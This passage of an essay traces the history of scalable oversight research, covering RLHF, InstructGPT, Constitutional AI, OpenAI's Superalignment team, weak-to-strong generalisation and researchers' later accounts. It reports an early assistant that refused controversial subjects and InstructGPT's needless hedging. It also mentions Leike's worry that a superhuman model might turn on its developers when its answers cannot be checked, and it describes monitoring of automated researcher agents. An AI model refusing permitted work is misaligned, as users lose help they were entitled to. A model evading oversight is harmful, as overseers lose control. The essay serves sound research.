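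The better argument for a break is that the purpose of debate changed. For most of the period from 2023 to 2026, researchers used debate to grade answers, and only a few used the grades to train models. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues argued that it was sensible to see how debate works with existing models before training new ones, and they named training as the next step. Some of them took that step two years later. The programme therefore looks more unfinished than abandoned, although someone who read only the published experiments in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that debate had become a method of evaluation.

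## What laboratories adopted and whom they employed

While researchers tested debate and critiques, their employers had to decide how to train the models they sold. The companies' products, strategy statements and author lists show which parts of the 2018 proposals they adopted.

### From summaries to ChatGPT

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a commercial model, in much the same way as its summarisation models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took most of their prompts from customers trying out earlier versions on a web page. Almost half the prompts asked for a piece of writing, and only 4% asked for a summary. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers to train the reward model.

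Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included a few examples to follow. *What just happened?* describes the GPT-3 in these comparisons as fine-tuned on sample answers, but it had no fine-tuning. The error makes the result look like stronger evidence for the reinforcement learning step than it is. Fine-tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3's original training.

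InstructGPT still picked up habits from the people who judged its answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately because there were too many unknown factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model gave such answers partly because they had instructed labellers to reward modesty about what one knows.

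Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gave the human judges no help in evaluating the model's outputs, though they seldom needed it. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that most tasks customers set the models were not very hard for people to supervise. The case for continuity therefore rests on the researchers' stated purpose. Ouyang and colleagues presented RLHF as part of a broader programme and called it a building block for debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. They also acknowledged that they were not directly facing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

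ChatGPT came partly from a project more closely linked to oversight. *What just happened?* identifies its direct predecessor as WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. Several researchers motivated by alignment worked on WebGPT, including Wu and William Saunders, who both also worked on critique models. OpenAI counted web browsing among its ways of helping people evaluate answers, because the model supplied quotations and links that a person could check. A researcher from that time described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but left out browsing, and with it the sources that had helped people judge the answers. Browsing was also unreliable, which was an ordinary engineering reason to drop it.

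### Replacing labels with principles

Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, also worked on assistants from the start. Its paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed testing alignment methods on language assistants, with the aim of making them helpful, honest and harmless. The company then trained an assistant by RLHF and found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers as harmless, so the assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects.

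Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgments, based on 16 principles that the researchers had written:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply. Asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. The researchers' instructions tell the model to criticise its answer and then rewrite it. It writes that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy, and the new answer advises against it. The model does this four times, each time with a principle picked at random.
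3. A second model learns to imitate the rewritten answers.
4. This second model writes two answers to each of about 183,000 such prompts, and another model picks the less harmful one. One principle tells it to favour what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be likelier to say.
5. A reward model learns from these choices and from about 135,000 human choices about helpfulness. The rest is ordinary RLHF.

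Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harmlessness. The test somewhat favoured the new method, because by then crowdworkers had been told to choose answers in which the assistant explained its objections rather than evasive ones. The older labels came from people who had simply picked the more harmless answer.

The self-criticism in step 2 looks like the critique models that OpenAI built the same year, but the critiques seem to have made little difference. They were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they rewrote their answers without first critiquing them. Training for too long also caused a familiar problem, in which the assistant began to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts.

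Whether Constitutional AI extends human oversight or abandons it depends on what counts as supervision. Bai and colleagues wrote that they wanted to make human supervision more efficient, transparent and targeted, not to remove it, and they cited the 2018 papers on debate and amplification as proposals with the same purpose. But in those proposals a person judges with help, whereas in Constitutional AI no person judges harmlessness during training. People write the principles beforehand, compare answers for helpfulness, and test the finished assistant.

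If our judge who hasn't read the novel used this method, she would write "prefer the summary that is faithful to the book" and leave a model to decide which summary that is. If the model missed the false ending, nothing in the procedure would alert her. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of supervision can keep up only if the supervising AI grows as capable as the system it supervises and stays aligned with people's goals. The method is therefore a good way to reduce the time and expense of judgments that people can make. Crowdworkers, for example, can usually recognise advice on breaking into a network as harmful, but they are slow and expensive. For judgments that people can't make, the method depends on already having a trustworthy AI judge.

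### Recursion with an end point

In August 2022 OpenAI named recursive reward modelling as the basis of its "main direction". It listed its book summaries, browsing model and critiques as examples, along with a planned set of coding tasks that people could not reliably evaluate alone. OpenAI also warned that an assistant's subtle biases could grow when people rely on it to evaluate other models. This is the clearest evidence that a laboratory still saw itself as following a 2018 proposal more than two years after GPT-3.

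In the same statement, OpenAI gave the method a more limited role. It wrote that there was no known alignment method that would scale indefinitely and that finding one was probably very difficult. It aimed instead to build an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and to leave later problems to that system. The plan relied on the claim that alignment research is much easier to evaluate than to produce, which applies the main assumption of recursive reward modelling to the researchers' own work.

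Leike later put rough numbers on this in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He wanted to be able to align models trained with up to about 10,000 times the effective compute of a human-level model, and guessed that this might take two or three rounds of recursive reward modelling. He left superintelligence, which he put at more than ten billion times the compute, to the automated researchers. Lakatos would probably call this a revision of the protective belt, since it keeps the idea of AI-assisted supervision but narrows the range of models it has to work for.

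In July 2023 OpenAI gave the plan to a new team called Superalignment, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), most of the earlier alignment team joined, and OpenAI pledged the new team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, over four years. In AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike's examples of work for an automated researcher included deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight. So people needed scalable oversight to supervise a researcher that was itself supposed to improve scalable oversight.

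The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after both leaders had left, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised computing power. Using the pledge to measure OpenAI's effort on oversight would therefore overestimate that effort.

Google DeepMind's 2025 strategy paper, which uses the term "amplified oversight", stays closer to the 2018 proposals because it still aims to help people judge. But it also suggests using debates to monitor systems already in use, and having the previous generation of AI, once aligned, judge the next. This second suggestion would replace the human judge with a model, as Constitutional AI does.

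By 2026 the idea of an automated researcher had been tested in an experiment. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, that work in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix one known fault in a model. Each agent reads a survey of earlier methods, proposes its own, trains the model and posts the result on a shared leaderboard. A monitor must approve the code, and a separate evaluator prevents the agents from accessing the test data.

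This set-up avoids the hardest part of OpenAI's 2022 plan, which was judging difficult research with an assistant's help. The agents work on faults that researchers can already measure, so benchmark scores show which method is best. For a fault without a good benchmark, someone would still have to judge the research with an assistant's help.

### Leaving the supervisor weak

In December 2023 members of the Superalignment team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). They asked whether a strong model can learn to outperform the weaker supervisor that trains it. Their approach gives the supervisor no help. They reasoned that a strong model has already learned a great deal from its original training text, so imperfect labels might be enough to show it which of its abilities to use.

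Suppose our judge labels summaries as accurate or inaccurate and makes many mistakes. A strong model trained on her labels might learn the task she intends, which is to pick out accurate summaries, and do it better than she can. It might instead learn to predict her labels, in which case it would approve the false ending.

Nobody in 2023 had a superhuman model to test this on, so the researchers used a small model in place of the person:

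1. They train a small model on correct answers. It then labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. They train a large model on these labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

They then calculate how much of the gap the large model has closed despite the poor labels:

gap recovered = (large model on poor labels − small model) / (large model on correct answers − small model).

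If the accuracies are 75%, 60% and 90%, the large model has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 50% of the gap. A model that copied all of its supervisor's mistakes would recover 0%.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median recovery across 22 sets of language questions was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the researchers added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. But students usually recovered only about 10% on the task closest to RLHF, which was predicting human preferences from ChatGPT's training data. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

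The experiment may also be too easy in some ways. The large models were trained on plenty of text by people who could do these tasks well, whereas a superhuman model may have to use knowledge that no person has written down. A superhuman model will also be very good at predicting how people think, so it may imitate a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 could imitate a small model's.

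Weak-to-strong generalisation addresses the harder version of the programme's problem but does not share its hard core, the idea that people can supervise stronger systems if AI helps them. If the method worked perfectly, people would not need that help. Burns and colleagues made this distinction when they contrasted improving human supervision with generalising beyond it. They also grouped the three 2018 proposals with work that had been "restricted to primarily theoretical frameworks and toy problems". Leike, who had written one of those proposals, was a co-author.

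Ansh, in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, called scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation orthogonal approaches to the same problem and urged researchers to treat them as one direction. Leike listed ways to combine them in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. For example, people could judge answers with an AI assistant's help, and the strongest model could then generalise from those judgments. He was reluctant to depend on generalisation alone, which he called a "leap of faith". He thought a superhuman model would probably know when nobody could check its answers, which would be a natural time for it to turn on its developers.

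This is more accurately described as a rival programme that can share tools with the old one. One of its experiments resembles recursive reward modelling in that each model in a chain labels data for a slightly larger one, but no step gives a human judge better information. The chain helped with chess puzzles, made little difference on language questions and did not help on the ChatGPT preference data.

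Weak-to-strong generalisation, the rival to scalable oversight, stayed small. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that between 2 and 20 people worked on it full time, although Burns, Leike and colleagues had announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI and especially encouraged work on this approach. The review also classified *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which gave debaters and judges chess-style ratings, as weak-to-strong generalisation. A count by topic would therefore depend on how the person counting classified such studies.

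### Where the people went

The researchers behind the 2018 proposals had scattered by 2022:

| Researcher | Employer in 2018 | Employer in 2022 | Work around 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving (debate) | OpenAI | DeepMind | Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human judgments |
| Paul Christiano (amplification) | OpenAI | Alignment Research Center | Theory of how to get a model to reveal what it knows |
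| Jan Leike (recursive reward modelling) | DeepMind | OpenAI | InstructGPT, critique models |
| Dario Amodei (co-author on debate and amplification) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Constitutional AI |

Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Leike from DeepMind to OpenAI. Christiano's Reflection team at OpenAI had run the 2020 summarisation experiment, but by the time of InstructGPT the corresponding work came from the Alignment team, led by Ryan Lowe and Leike. The InstructGPT paper lists Christiano and Amanda Askell, Irving's co-author on the plan to have people play the debaters, as authors and notes that both had since left OpenAI.

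These moves are the best evidence in the staff record for a break around 2020–2021. In those years OpenAI lost the main researchers behind two of the three proposals, and the researcher behind amplification turned to a different theoretical problem. But the work continued at OpenAI. Wu and Long Ouyang worked on the summaries, the books, InstructGPT and the critiques. Irving's colleagues on Sparrow included Nat McAleese and Maja Trębacz, who later built CriticGPT at OpenAI. After leaving OpenAI in 2024, Leike took up scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation at Anthropic, again with the aim of aligning an automated researcher.

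In 2022, three of the four men in the table were training assistants on human or AI feedback, each at a different company. Their employers alone don't show whether the programme had spread or whether each man had joined a company that needed a good chatbot.

### Counting papers

A count of papers by topic might show whether language models redirected the field in 2019 or 2020. Kirchner and colleagues made such a count in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), using preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. Forum posts grew rapidly between 2012 and 2022. Preprints also grew rapidly in the last few years of that period. The first collection had wrongly shown a decline because it started from a bibliography compiled in early 2020 and missed many later papers. The researchers found the growth when they trained a program to recognise alignment papers and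 searched again.

They also had software group the articles by their titles and abstracts. One of the five groups covered agents trained by reinforcement learning, and another covered systems that turn an input into an output, with language models as the typical example. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) borrows these groups and puts reward learning in the agent group and scalable oversight in the input-output group, which splits the 2018 programme in two. If the input-output group grew at the expense of the agent group, that could simply mean that the same researchers had moved from Atari games to text, as they had planned.

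*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is a later count that covers only companies. It sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest category was "enhancing human feedback", with 31 papers, followed by interpreting the inner workings of models, with 19. Delaney, Guest and Williams also had to publish a correction, because their code had left out relevant papers.

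This shows that feedback was a major subject of the companies' published research after GPT-3, though the data exclude unpublished work and offer no earlier period for comparison. The category combines debate and amplification with RLHF and AI feedback, so we can learn little from it about the three proposals. Delaney and colleagues separate these methods when they discuss incentives. RLHF and AI feedback make a chatbot less likely to offend its users, which protects a company's reputation, whereas debate and amplification were still too undeveloped to improve a product. Adoption therefore shows where companies put their effort, but we can't infer their motives from it, because a company that cared only about sales would have adopted the same methods in the same order as one working through the 2018 plans.

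By 2026 "alignment" had become a common topic well beyond the group that wrote the proposals. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) found 497 papers on it in a single archive of language-processing research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a study of how the field treats values, chose four papers with more than 1,000 citations each as its canonical starting points: the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, Anthropic's two papers on its early assistants, and the InstructGPT paper. The list includes none of the three 2018 proposals, and in all four papers the judge works without help. The choice was partly subjective, and a study of values has less reason to include debate than a study of oversight would, but these four papers are still what Kuhn would call exemplars.

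## What participants later said about the turn

Several of these researchers have since explained what they were trying to do. Their accounts describe plans and motives that the published experiments don't record, but they call for more caution than the experiments do. After ChatGPT set off a commercial race, people had reason to protect their reputations if they had worked on RLHF, or to justify their decision if they had turned against the companies.

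### Irving before ChatGPT

In July 2022, four years after the debate paper and a few months before ChatGPT, Filan began *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* by asking what had happened to debate. Irving, who by then led a safety team at DeepMind, answered that he was still working on it.

Irving had just published three papers that did not look like work on debate. One of them described GopherCite, a language model that supports its answers with quotations from sources it has looked up. Irving explained that debates will settle few disputes if they can end only in facts the judge already knows, and that quotations give the judge many more facts to check. He had also found that summarising was less self-contained than he had expected, because a good summary may have to explain jargon or convert a currency using information that isn't in the article. A model that could look things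 up would let people ask about whatever they liked.

Irving had changed his idea of debate in one respect. In the 2018 version the judge said nothing until the end, which he now considered a mistake. A debater who thinks she is winning should want to ask what the judge thinks so far, because the judge may have misunderstood something and there may still be time to correct it.

Irving admitted that he had not yet built a full debate with several rounds, and that nobody knew which version would work, if any. His account is more credible because of this admission and because he spoke before anyone could have wanted to justify or disown ChatGPT. Later work also partly supports him, since DeepMind researchers published debates between models in 2024 and trained models through debate in 2026. But he was an employee describing his current work, and almost any language-model project can easily be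 presented as preparation for debate.

Irving explained the original move to language much as the 2019 paper on GPT-2 had. He, Christiano and Amodei had worked out safety methods as thought experiments and small mathematical models, and needed language to try them out. Filan pointed out that the published work seemed to go the other way, using human judgments to improve language models. Irving replied that alignment research needs language whatever the task is, so choosing language as the task leaves fewer things to build. A company that wanted a chatbot would have made the same choice for other reasons. Irving accepted that his work might speed up AI development, but he saw no way to avoid this because he thought people would need to be able to oversee strong models.

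### Why safety researchers wanted stronger models

*What just happened?* quotes two books by journalists that report similar reasons from the time of GPT-2. In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao writes that Amodei told her in 2019, "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on". He wanted the model to be strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. In *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby quotes Irving, who recalled that the team struggled to make language models follow instructions and eventually decided to "just make the language models stronger".

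Amodei's statement is the better evidence of motive because he made it at the time, though he was speaking for his company to a reporter. He also told Hao that nobody knew what AGI would look like, so OpenAI looked for systems to practise on that posed some of the same difficulties. Hao objects that this makes sense only if AGI is coming anyway, and she believes that only OpenAI could have set off the race to build such large models. Richard Ngo, who wrote *What just happened?*, thinks she underestimates how much falling computing costs would have led others to the same models. As Ngo understands it, Amodei also scaled up GPT-3 to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

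Mallaby writes that Amodei, Irving and Christiano all favoured the aggressive scaling that started the race. Ngo disputes this. He says Christiano told him he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, and he understands that Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI while Irving supported it. This account comes from an interested party, years later. If it is right, the people behind amplification and debate disagreed about the step that is supposed to have ended their programme.

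Irving then took the case for language to DeepMind. According to Mallaby, he brought a paper he had written at OpenAI called "Language Is Enough". Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, thought language was of limited value to a system with no experience of the physical world. Irving answered that the people who wrote the text had that experience, and the text preserved what they had learned. Ngo, who was at DeepMind then, recalls that its only language work in 2018 and 2019 took place in game-like environments. In 2019 he and Leike worked on training virtual characters to follow written instructions. In 2020 Irving and a colleague, Jack Rae, began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

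These accounts suggest that language models did not simply arrive from outside and overturn the oversight programme. The first GPT was mainly the work of two other OpenAI researchers, Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. But Amodei pushed for GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly because he thought safety research needed them, and Irving helped bring large language models to DeepMind. If Amodei and Irving remember their reasons correctly, stronger language models were partly a tool for the programme, like the bigger telescope in Lakatos's example. Unlike the telescope, the models were also what worried Amodei and Irving.

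### Christiano's schedule

Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, two months after ChatGPT's release. He wrote that he had first published on the subject in 2015. After joining OpenAI in 2017, he considered using a program to supply the feedback in a first experiment, but Amodei persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

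Christiano had also meant to move to language much sooner than the published papers suggest. In mid-2017 Radford helped him build a prototype with an older type of language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano planned to have RLHF working on language models by mid-2018 and a first version of amplification working on them by the end of that year. He later judged both estimates too short by a factor of about 2.5.

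Counting from mid-2017, the first project should have taken one year but took a little over two, since the GPT-2 experiments came out in September 2019. The second should have taken a year and a half. Multiplying that by the factor of 2.5 puts its completion in the spring of 2021, a few months before OpenAI published its book summaries. So Christiano probably counts the book summaries as the amplification prototype, as the OpenAI team did.

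If Christiano's account is accurate, RLHF and amplification on language models were parts of one plan that predated the first GPT, and that plan was behind schedule when GPT-3 appeared. He was recalling a private schedule more than five years later, and he had an obvious interest in showing that RLHF had been a first step. But his account fits the 2018 papers and Irving's 2019 talk, and Christiano named colleagues who could have contradicted him.

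He gave two main reasons for starting with RLHF. The first was that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they took little interest in what might go wrong once it worked. The second was that debate and recursive reward modelling also need a reward learned from such judgments. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, adds another reason in a comment on *What just happened?*. He argues that without a simple method for comparison, researchers could not tell whether debate worked because of the debate or because of the human labels that went into it. In DeepMind's 2026 debate training, for example, a run without a critic showed how much the critic contributed.

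Christiano also said that his basic view had not changed since 2015. He still thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was for people, perhaps with AI help, to judge its actions by their expected consequences and train it on those judgments. This is very close to what a Lakatosian would call the programme's hard core. However, plain RLHF also fits the description, because the AI help is optional.

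### A dispute about ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in a comment on the post that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that training on good sample conversations would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a chatbot that anyone could use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He also thought John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good even without Christiano's earlier work. Habryka did not think this showed much about what others would have done, because Schulman himself cared about safety.

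Their estimates, none of which anyone can check, were closer than their rhetoric suggested. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which makes his $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought it forward by a few days.

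Some evidence bears on the narrower question of whether imitation would have done as well. The book experiment, which Christiano co-authored, counts against his view, because adding comparisons helped more than adding sample summaries. But it concerned short passages and can't explain a chatbot's popularity. Ngo cited the comparison of InstructGPT with an untuned GPT-3, which does not isolate the effect of RLHF. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently had no RLHF and behaved badly in public. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained it poorly even by the standards of models without RLHF.

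During this exchange Christiano admitted a mistake that is more useful for dating the turn. He had expected debate and the splitting of questions to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He now thought he had been wrong by a factor of about 100, and called this his big miscalculation. The mistake also supported the objection he found most compelling, that he could have left RLHF to others and meanwhile worked on methods better suited to small models.

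The miscalculation would explain how years could pass between RLHF and the next step without anyone abandoning the plan. Other evidence is consistent with it. Cotra doubted in 2021 that models could give judges much help, and Anthropic's early debaters could not sustain an argument for several rounds. Although a bad forecast is easier to admit than a change of purpose, Christiano offered his as a point in his critics' favour.

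### Ngo's case for a break

Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?* he dates a partial change in ideas to around OpenAI's founding in 2015, and treats *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Christiano's essays as its main early texts. He thinks Christiano was right that AGI could come from existing techniques, but calls the change partial because, in his view, Christiano did not establish a research strategy that could be kept separate from building more capable AI. Scalable oversight then became a halfway stage towards what Ngo calls "pragmatic alignment", in which people accept almost any argument that advancing AI will eventually help safety.

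His main criticism is that the theories of oversight were "immediately decoupled" from the engineering. He sees little in the RLHF papers that a far-sighted developer interested only in capabilities would have done differently. For example, he says Christiano's case for amplification relied on the safety of imitating people, while the papers added RLHF to improve performance.

That example is weak because the 2018 amplification paper already predicted that important applications would use a reward model instead of imitation, and Christiano remembers planning RLHF and amplification together. Ngo's broader observation is stronger. The judge had no help in either the 2019 or the 2020 run, so only the researchers' later work can show whether oversight was their aim.

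Ngo says that, to a first approximation, the next thing never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled oversight research at OpenAI, and says that neither went very far. But OpenAI published the book summaries and two critique models, and researchers at New York University, Anthropic and DeepMind ran debates, so his claim is wrong if he means that nobody ran the experiments. It is much more plausible as a description of how companies train the models they sell. Constitutional AI replaced some human judgments in that training with a model's, and no company is known to have made debate its standard method.

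Even that judgment depends on what companies disclose. In the same discussion, Marks wrote that he publishes less of his work than before, because some of it is routine, some would reveal details of Anthropic's training, and some would make rival models more valuable. If a company used critiques or debates in training, outsiders might not learn about it for years.

Ngo acknowledges that he joined OpenAI largely for the money and prestige, and that he once voted down a forum post on the subject because he was afraid of alienating the company. His current work also gives him a stake. He works on agent foundations, a theoretical approach to alignment, and says he hopes to persuade talented people to do more foundational research. He also decided not to treat people's stated motives as authoritative. This helps him notice self-deception, but it makes his account hard to refute, because he can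 read a sincere statement about safety as a rationalisation.

Ngo did change his mind on some points when readers gave him evidence. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size. After learning that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, he retracted the claim and said he had inferred it from Amodei's role in the work. Another reader told him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of Christiano's approach, had praised the 2020 summarisation paper for measuring how training breaks down when a model is optimised too hard for its reward. Ngo replied that this moved him a little towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that "just looks bad in hindsight".

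### Three changes, several dates

A researcher who co-wrote the 2018 reward modelling paper and became a professor soon after GPT-3 gives a different date. He remembers practical alignment research gaining ground slowly for years and then surging from 2020. GPT-3 could do a great deal, but it took skill to get good work out of it, so methods for making models do what people wanted became commercially valuable. Before that, he says, students who wanted to work on alignment often had professors who called it a waste of time. In 2021 and especially 2022, established researchers began coming to him with fears of human extinction.

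He is describing the growth of a field, which need not mean that anyone in the original group changed their mind. Most of the newcomers wanted to make existing models more useful and paid little attention to superhuman ones. With enough of them, the typical alignment paper would have changed even if every author from 2018 had carried on as before. He also thinks the methods that spread did little to make AI trustworthy, a limitation he had insisted the 2018 paper mention.

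The accounts disagree less once these changes are separated:

| Account | Ideas | Experiments | The field and its money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving, speaking to Filan | Still aiming at debate in 2022 | Moved to language at OpenAI; full debates not yet built | No date given |
| Christiano | Basic view unchanged since 2015 | Language prototype in 2017; debate and splitting needed far larger models than expected | Sees ChatGPT as revealing progress that people had missed |
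| Ngo, in *What just happened?* | Partial shift around 2015 | RLHF on simple agents, then on language models; next step mostly missing | Surge of investment after ChatGPT |
| Co-author of the reward modelling paper | Saw the method's limits in 2018 | Practical work surged from 2020 | Interest grew from 2020, alarm in 2021–2022 |

The case for a break in 2019–2020 is therefore strongest for the field as a whole. A professor would have noticed that change first, because he saw which subjects students and colleagues took up. Irving and Christiano had been planning to use language models for years, so they saw GPT-3 as a better version of something they already expected. Neither was well placed to notice a break in his own work, because each could fit whatever he did next into a long-standing aim.

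ChatGPT marks a turn in these accounts too, but mainly in money and public attention. Habryka and Ngo both blame it for speeding up the race between companies. Neither says it gave researchers a new way to help a judge.
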